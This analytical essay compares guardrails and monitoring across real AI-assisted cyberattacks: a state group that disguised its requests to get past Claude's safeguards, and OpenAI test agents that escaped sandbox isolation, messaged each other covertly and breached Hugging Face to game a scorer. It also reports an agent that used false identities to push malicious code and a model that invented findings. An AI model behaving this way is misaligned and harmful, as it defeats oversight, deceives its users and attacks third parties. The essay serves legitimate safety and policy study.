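Even a seven-month delay protects only about one hospital in eight at 2 per cent a month, but nearly four in five at 20 per cent. Delay and downstream defence are therefore more useful together than alone.

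The table also shows that refusing to help defenders can undo the benefit of delay. If strict guardrails slowed the repair work so that hospitals patched at 10 per cent a month instead of 20, 48 per cent would still be exposed after seven months, compared with 41 per cent after only four months at the faster rate. Delay is therefore more useful when defenders have access. Maintainers of widely used software are good candidates for early access because a single repair by them can protect every hospital that installs it.

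A developer's guardrails can still reduce misuse after an open model with similar capabilities is released. They may not stop sophisticated attackers, who can use the open model instead, but some amateurs will give up when a familiar service refuses them, and the developer can monitor those who keep trying. Removing the guardrails because determined attackers have alternatives would also help people who would never have looked for one.

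## Real attacks with and without a malicious user

Guardrails prevent harm only if attackers would have done less damage without the model's help, and reports on real attacks seldom establish that. Two of the best-documented cases also differ in whether anyone intended the harm. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps on its own.)

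### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, a group it describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

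The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of their requests. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, such as finding flaws, writing attack code, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to attack, whether to use the passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

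Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse.

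Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Its report names no victims, includes no technical traces that outside investigators could check, and doesn't explain how it linked the group to China. The estimate of Claude's share of the work is based on the volume and speed of requests, which reached several per second. That is good evidence of automation, but automated systems can make many useless requests, so Claude may not have contributed as much to the attacks' success as its share of the activity suggests. Anthropic has an interest in presenting Claude as powerful and useful to defenders, though it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed.

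### Whether stronger guardrails would have prevented the intrusions

Guardrails failed to stop the attack, but the campaign doesn't show how much harm better ones would have prevented. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group, relied mostly on open-source security tools, and its own programming went mainly into connecting them to Claude. If better guardrails had blocked it, the group might have hired more people or used another model, such as an open-weight one that was several months behind.

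Suppose the "handful" was five successful intrusions. If the group would have attacked the same 30 organisations without Claude and done equally well, perfect guardrails on Claude would have prevented none of the intrusions. But if people did a fifth of the work and Claude did the rest, the same staff working alone might have attacked only six organisations and, at the same success rate, broken into one. Claude would then account for the other four intrusions. Both scenarios fit Anthropic's report, which doesn't give the group's success rate without Claude, the time the group spent checking false results, or what it did after losing its accounts.

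The case is also weak evidence about Murray and colleagues' numerical estimates. Their simulated experts expected AI to mislead skilled spies. Claude's invented findings fit that prediction, but a professional group still used Claude against about 30 targets. The simulated experts also never gave the number of attempts as the main reason for a change in losses, whereas running many attacks at once seems to have been one of Claude's main benefits to GTG-1002.

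Refusals failed in this case, but monitoring eventually worked. Stronger refusals might have pushed the group towards an open-weight model that nobody was monitoring, and then no developer could have warned the victims.

Anthropic warns that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns. GTG-1002 was well funded and professional, so its success doesn't show whether they could. Guardrails may matter more against less experienced groups, because they have fewer alternatives.

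More cases would help only if they included better information about the alternatives. Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026, and Malpedia, an online index of malicious software, lists 37 groups under that report. Such a list contains only misuse that a company caught, and it leaves out people who gave up when a model refused to help them. It could grow because misuse became more common or because detection improved.

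### How agents under test attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a particular software flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents.

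OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the isolation failed. The agents could install software through a shared internal service. They started using it to exchange messages, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these details, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in, gain administrator-level access and copy four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

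OpenAI let three outsiders study part of the incident, two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The two accounts differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had produced them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

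The remedy depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If the agents were trying to get answers, OpenAI could reduce the incentive by keeping solutions off outside websites, but that would have made little difference if the agents were trying to fool the scorer.

The attack is better documented than the GTG-1002 campaign. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible. The two companies then discovered that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's AI incidents were a publicity stunt, but that is hard to reconcile with this sequence of events.

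### The conditions OpenAI blames

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its best evidence concerns the tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the 898 tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

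This comparison is stronger evidence than an explanation constructed afterwards, because agents in the same evaluation faced different tasks. But it doesn't isolate the effect of impossibility. Some unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, and agents probably spent longer on the unsolved tasks. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work, so the extra time may explain part of the difference.

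Training seems to have contributed too. OpenAI found cases where a model had cheated during training and received a reward for it, which makes later cheating more likely. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and training reinforced that behaviour. METR couldn't check this explanation because its investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training.

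OpenAI's staff also had chances to intervene, as Axios emphasises in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking tests, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the tests. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software service. They took the service offline and blocked the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new way to exchange messages and were using a different flaw to get out.

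OpenAI removed one apparent cause, but the behaviour returned. The first flaw can't have been directly necessary for the later attack, because another flaw took its place, so its direct contribution was small by Ord's measure. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so the flaw may have contributed indirectly by giving the model a chance to learn the behaviour.

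The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its team had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

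OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published findings. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* calls these terms extremely restrictive and wants investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR says that OpenAI was very forthcoming with data and, except where noted in METR's report, removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

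### Other breaches during tests

Anthropic has reported a similar problem. It said that Claude had hacked three organisations during an evaluation, according to Mobile Europe.

A misconfigured test can cause an attack even if the model follows its instructions. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular in which its models were supposed to attack a fictional website without internet access. Irregular had accidentally left the environment connected to the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real website, apparently by mistake. Checking the network connection and the target's name would have helped, but training the model to respect the limits of its task might not have, because the attack appeared to be within those limits.

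### AISI's tests with the classifiers off

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
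|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful rather than on a reliable technical barrier. AISI also isn't sure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

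The percentages in the table are less reliable because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Its only run with unsanctioned actions might have gone differently if AISI had tested the model separately.

AISI suggests several causes, including the agents' persistence, hard or misconfigured tasks, unrestricted internet access and the lack of rules about using it. Some of these match OpenAI's explanation for the Hugging Face attack. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so fixing impossible tasks would not be enough to prevent them. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards.

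AISI later tested this kind of behaviour in simulations, where agents could not reach real people. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its own tests showed that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while a hacking challenge rewards the skills that such an attack requires. Astra is also more capable, so it could complete more attacks than its predecessor even if it attempted no more of them.

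### What a comparison with safeguards on would show

Neither of these AISI results shows how much difference the classifiers would have made. AISI ran the whole July evaluation with them off, so their absence can't explain why 10 runs went wrong and 112 did not. It's possible, though, that none of the 10 would have gone wrong with the classifiers on. The September result compares Astra with earlier OpenAI models, not one model with and without classifiers.

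OpenAI has come closest to a comparison. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product, Codex. But OpenAI changed both at once, and its report does not give the underlying rates. The experiments also did not test classifiers.

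A hundredfold drop in that rate might not reduce harm by the same factor. METR found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so reducing the 700 attacking agents to 7 might have prevented the break-in. But a few successful agents can do a lot of damage, and OpenAI traces the main break-in to one instance of the research model.

OpenAI makes a weaker claim about the classifiers, which is that they would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. That is plausible, since the whole evaluation consists of hacking, but the classifiers would then have interfered with the test as well as the attack. OpenAI would have learned much less about what its models could do.

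A more useful safeguard for such tests would allow attacks on the assigned target and block everything else. OpenAI has something similar in Codex, where a second model reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. However, replaying records can't show what the agents would have done after being stopped, and these agents had already found new routes when OpenAI blocked earlier ones.

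AISI could test such a reviewer by running its simulations with and without it, using the same model and tasks. If, for example, a model attacked systems outside its task in 30 per cent of runs without the reviewer and in 15 per cent with it, AISI would need about 120 runs in each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If the rate fell from 6 to 3 per cent, it would need about 750 runs in each setting. These numbers assume that runs are independent, so agents must not be able to leave tools or messages for agents in other runs.

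Comparing the incidents with earlier tests would not show whether the missing classifiers contributed. AISI describes testing with classifiers off as common practice, and says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models but was too slow to reconsider as capabilities advanced. Because the missing classifiers were not new, the comparison would suggest that the models' new abilities caused the incidents. But both could be causes, since a missing safeguard matters more when the model can do more damage.

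### The two causal chains

Both chains end in a cyberattack, but only the first begins with a malicious user. In the first, spies who want information get Claude's help despite its safeguards and use it to break into networks. In the second, OpenAI gives a hacking test to agents with reduced safeguards, and the agents, looking for ways to cheat, escape the test environment and break into Hugging Face.

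| Link in the chain | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Shared factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Spies want secret information | Agents try to pass a test | No |
| Capability | Claude can carry out most of an attack | OpenAI's models can do the same | Yes |
| Safeguards on the model | Attackers evade them | OpenAI switches some off | Yes, for different reasons |
| Route to the target | Attackers direct Claude to it | Agents escape from isolation | No |
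| Weaknesses at the target | Software flaws and stolen passwords | Software flaws and exposed login details | Yes |
| Detection by the developer | After some intrusions have succeeded | After the attack has ended | Yes |

The guardrails example in the January 2025 international report describes only the chain that involves malicious actors. OpenAI has since named both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as routes to severe harm that its safeguards for Astra must cover.

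Safeguards are a factor in both chains, but they had to detect a lying user in the case of GTG-1002 and an AI system going beyond a legitimate assignment in the case of the agents. Checking users' identities might have stopped GTG-1002's spies, but it could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, where the users were OpenAI's own researchers. Better isolation would have helped with the agents but not with the spies.

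Fixing the target's weaknesses helps whether or not a malicious user is involved, as does monitoring that can stop an attack under way. Guardrails can also hinder defenders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran into guardrails when it tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.
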